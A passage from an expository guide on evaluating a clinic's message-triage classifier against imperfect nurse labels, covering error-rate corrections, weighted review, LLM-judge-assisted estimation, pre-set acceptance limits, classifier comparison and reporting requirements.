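The correction adds uncertainty because e is an estimate. Eight errors in 100 are compatible with a rate from 4.1% to 15.0%. At 4.1%, the classifier's corrected error rate would be 11.9%, and at 15.0% it would be zero. Lee and colleagues' interval includes both sources of uncertainty. A simplified version, using the effective sample of 108, runs from 0% to about 18%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. As explained earlier, the true error rate depends on how many of the experts' mistakes (here about 32) the classifier shares:

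| Nurses' mistakes that the classifier shares | Classifier's errors | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 − 32 = 28 | 7% |
| about 3 (independent mistakes) | about 33 | 8.3% |
| 16 | 60 − 16 + 16 = 60 | 15% |
| 32 | 60 + 32 = 92 | 23% |

The nurses' labels look the same in all four rows, and the simple formula gives 8.3% every time. If the classifier shares many of the nurses' mistakes, the formula makes it look much safer than it is.

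*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an extreme case. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% is compared with a reference standard that is wrong on 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the classifier appears 74% accurate, and the formula recovers the true error rate of 20%. If the classifier shares all the reference standard's mistakes, it appears 90% accurate. The disagreement rate is then 10%, equal to e, so the formula gives an error rate of zero.

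A classifier is likely to share the experts' mistakes when it has learned from labels by the same kind of expert, or when it and the experts see the same incomplete input. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two corrections for medical tests in simulations, and both failed when the test and the reference standard tended to err on the same patients. The better one could also return impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when a disease was very rare or very common. In the clinic's formula, the error rate is negative if D is smaller than e. This can happen by chance, but it may also mean that the classifier shares the experts' mistakes or that e is too high for these inputs.

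### A second review, with weights

To find out how many mistakes the two sides share, someone has to check cases on which they agree. Suppose two senior doctors review all 60 disagreements and a random 68 of the 340 agreements, using the patients' records. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose they can settle every case. (Unresolved cases would turn the result into a range.)

| | Edits | Reviewed | Classifier wrong | Weight | Estimated classifier errors |
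|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and nurses disagree | 60 | 60 | 38 | 1 | 38 |
| Classifier and nurses agree | 340 | 68 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 128 | 40 | | 48 |

The weight is the number of edits in a group divided by the number reviewed, so each reviewed agreement counts as five. The classifier's error rate is 48/400 = 12%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 40/128 = 31%, because the doctors reviewed every disagreement but only a fifth of the agreements.

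The nurses were wrong on the other 22 disagreements and on an estimated 10 agreements, a total of 32, or 8%. So the earlier estimate of e was right, but the simple formula still gave 8.3% for the classifier instead of 12%, because the nurses were wrong more often on the edits the classifier got wrong (21%) than on those it got right (6%). The general formula with these two rates gives 12%.

The estimate of 10 shared mistakes among the 340 agreements is uncertain because it is based on only two found in a sample of 68. The true number could be from about 3 to 34. If the classifier's errors cluster by pivot as strongly as the disagreements did, an approximate 95% interval for the 12% estimate is 6.7% to 20.5%. Most of this width comes from having only 40 pivots, so reviewing all the agreements would not narrow the interval much.

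Yang and colleagues used the same kind of weights to check an automatic judge, a program that decides whether a design still works after an edit. They split the judge's decisions into 40 groups by language model, type of edit and verdict, and drew 20 from each. Two experts labelled these 800 records independently (kappa about 0.80) and then agreed on final labels. The judge had marked half the sampled records as failures, so an unweighted count would put every language model's failure rate near 50%. The weighted rates ranged from 9% to 48%. The judge had missed some failures and understated the rate for two of the five language models, by 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points.

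### Adding automatic judgements

An assessor can also use an automatic judge to stretch a small number of expert labels. Suppose a language model labels 4,000 edits, and the nurses label a random 400 of them. By the language model's labels, the classifier is wrong on 11% of the 4,000 and on 12% of the 400. By the nurses' labels, it is wrong on 15% of the 400. The language model's figure is 3 points too low where the nurses can check it, so the combined estimate is 11% + 3% = 14%. In general,

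combined estimate = judge's average on all inputs + average of (expert − judge) on the inputs with both labels

Machine-learning researchers have called this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976, along with a theory of how to choose the sample. The formula removes the judge's average error however bad the judge is, but a bad judge saves little work.

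A refined version gives the judge's figures a weight λ:

experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all inputs − judge's average on the inputs with both labels)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the judge has no effect. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the assessor can choose the λ that makes it most precise. Suppose the language model reports 36 of the 60 disagreements that the nurses found, and 12 that they did not. The best λ is then 0.68, and the estimate is 15% + 0.68 × (11% − 12%) = 14.3%.

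*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the experts' verdicts that the judge's verdicts explain. Here R² is 0.38, so about 250 nurse labels would be needed instead of 400, ignoring clustering. The saving is useful but modest, considering that the language model found 60% of the disagreements. The combined estimate corrects only the language model's departures from the nurses, so the nurses' own mistakes remain in it.

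### Setting the limit first

The clinic now has several defensible figures. If nobody has fixed a limit, those who want the software can quote 8.3% and those who don't can quote 15%. The clinic should decide beforehand what the limit is, which figure it applies to and what happens if the interval includes the limit. For example, it could set the limit at 10%, accept the classifier only if the whole interval is below that, and reject it only if the whole interval is above.

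| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, edits treated as independent | 15% | 11.8% to 18.8% | reject |
| Raw, allowing for clustering | 15% | 9.5% to 22.9% | undecided |
| Corrected, assuming independent mistakes | 8.3% | 0% to 18% | undecided |
| Corrected by the second review | 12% | 6.7% to 20.5% | undecided |

Only the first row gives a clear verdict, and it does so by ignoring the clustering.

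There is no general way to choose the limit. The 10% applies to edits that an assessor wrote, so it can't be converted into a number of missed emergencies per year. A more natural benchmark is how others do on the same edits, such as the nurses (8%) or the clinic's current software. Missed urgent messages need a stricter limit than false alarms.

The limit determines how large the assessment must be. If the observed rate is 5%, the clinic needs an effective sample of about 139 to keep the whole interval below 10%. With ρ = 0.3, that takes 52 pivots with 10 edits each (520 labels) or 66 pivots with 4 edits each (264 labels). If the clinic wants separate limits for groups of messages, each group needs its own minimum number of cases.

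### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose a second classifier, B, disagrees with the nurses on 44 of the same 400 edits, and the first classifier, A, disagrees on 60. Both disagree with the nurses on 30 edits, A alone on another 30, and B alone on 14. B's disagreement rate is 4 percentage points lower than A's.

If the assessor treated the two results as separate samples, the interval for the difference would be −0.7 to 8.7 points. But an edit that is hard for A is often hard for B too, and comparing the two edit by edit removes that shared difficulty. The paired interval is 0.8 to 7.2, which favours B if the differences are independent. The differences can also cluster by pivot, and with a within-pivot correlation of only 0.1, the interval is −0.4 to 8.4 and the comparison is undecided. The assessor can account for both effects by resampling whole pivots many times, keeping the two classifiers'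 answers together, and measuring how much the difference varies.

Even a clear lead might come from imitating the nurses' mistakes. A shares about 10 of the nurses' 32 mistakes. If B learned from these nurses' labels and shares 20, it makes 44 − 12 + 20 = 52 errors, or 13%, against 12% for A. B would then be slightly worse than A despite disagreeing with the nurses less often. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. An imperfect reference standard seriously distorted the difference between two tests only when one test shared the standard's mistakes and the other did not.

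The same thing can happen with automatic judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates for the judge widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single correction could fit both. A combined estimate with a separate correction for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. An assessor should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each classifier.

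### Retrain, restrict, refer or reject

What the clinic should do depends on why the classifier fails. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, match three causes to three responses:

- If the training data has few examples of some kind of input, collect more and retrain.
- If the classes overlap, so that the input doesn't contain enough information to decide, let the classifier abstain and pass the case to a person.
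- If the classifier makes systematic errors on inputs that the training data covers well, the model may be too simple, and the developers should build a different one.

The clinic can start with the eight pivots that produced 44 of the 60 disagreements. On the other 320 edits, the classifier disagreed with the nurses on only 16, or 5%. Suppose the eight pivots are the only messages in which a parent writes about a child. If the training data contained few such messages, the developers should add more. Until then, the clinic could send every message about a child straight to a nurse.

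That 5% is too optimistic, because the clinic chose the rule after seeing where the failures were. Removing the worst fifth of any set of pivots lowers the failure rate among the rest. The clinic should test the rule on new pivots before relying on it. It should also check the workload, since nurses would still read a fifth of all messages if that share of what parents write falls under the rule.

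Restricting use works only if the clinic can recognise the risky messages in advance, and the classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to which messages are risky. Lahoti and colleagues describe an image classifier that was 94% confident in a wrong answer about a type of shirt that was rare in its training data. Referral helps only where people do better than the classifier, and these nurses get 8% of the edits wrong.

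The clinic should reject the classifier if its failures are spread over many kinds of messages and no simple rule separates them, or if the remaining messages would save the nurses little time. An undecided result is a weaker reason to reject it. The clinic could instead pay for more pivots, or run the classifier for a while without acting on its answers.

### Why tested edits make bad test data later

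Developers who see the 60 disagreements will want to train on them. Doing so can improve a classifier, but those edits then no longer measure its risk, because it may have memorised 400 answers without changing its behaviour on any other message. It may also have learned the nurses' mistakes.

Holding back some edits of each pivot for testing doesn't solve this, because they are nearly copies of the edits used in training. If the classifier will be used on new people, Anglin advises keeping all of each person's texts together in either the training data or the test data. Yang and colleagues do the same with the programs written for each design task. The clinic should split its data by pivot, and also by patient if some patients wrote several messages.

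Using these edits to choose between versions of the classifier makes the chosen version look better than it is, just as choosing settings on a validation set does. Suppose the developers test 20 versions on the 400 edits, and each has a true disagreement rate of 15%. If chance affected each version independently, the lowest measured rate would average about 8.6%. The real effect would be smaller because the versions are all tested on the same edits, so their chance errors are correlated.

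If the assessor picked the edits because they fooled the old classifier, it fails on all of them, so using them to compare it with a new classifier is unfair to the old one. The assessor should repeat the search on new pivots for both classifiers. The simplest way to plan for this is to draw twice as many pivots at the start as the first assessment needs and reserve half of them.

### What another team needs to see

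Most of what another team needs fits in a file with one row per edit. Each row should give the pivot's identifier, the original and edited text, the type of edit, every expert's label, the classifier's answer and score, and the probability with which the assessor selected that edit for review. With this file, the team can recompute the figures, resample by pivot and try another reference standard. If privacy rules prevent sharing the texts, the other columns are still enough to check the arithmetic.

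The written report should state the following. Several of the points on intervals and automatic judges come from Fiedler's checklist.

- **Classifier and use:** the version, the decision threshold, the intended use, and any earlier training, tuning or selection on these pivots or edits.
- **Limit:** its value, the figure it applies to, who set it and on what date.
- **Pivots:** where they came from, how the assessor drew them and which ones the assessor excluded.
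- **Edits:** who or what wrote them, with what instructions, how many the assessor discarded and why, and whether the classifier's answers influenced the choice.
- **Experts:** how many there were, their qualifications, what information they had and whether they saw the classifier's answer before giving their own.
- **Reference standard:** the rule for combining labels, the treatment of disputed cases, and the results at each level of agreement.
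- **Counts:** misses and false alarms separately, for each type of edit and each group that matters.
- **Interval:** the formula, the within-pivot correlation, and which sources of chance the interval covers (pivots, edits, experts or the estimated error rates).
- **Corrections:** the raw figure next to every corrected one, the experts' estimated error rate and its source, and how many agreements someone checked for shared mistakes.
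- **Automatic judge:** the version, its error rates for each classifier, and the size of the expert sample behind them.
- **Changes of plan:** anything the assessor decided after seeing results, including rules for restricting use.
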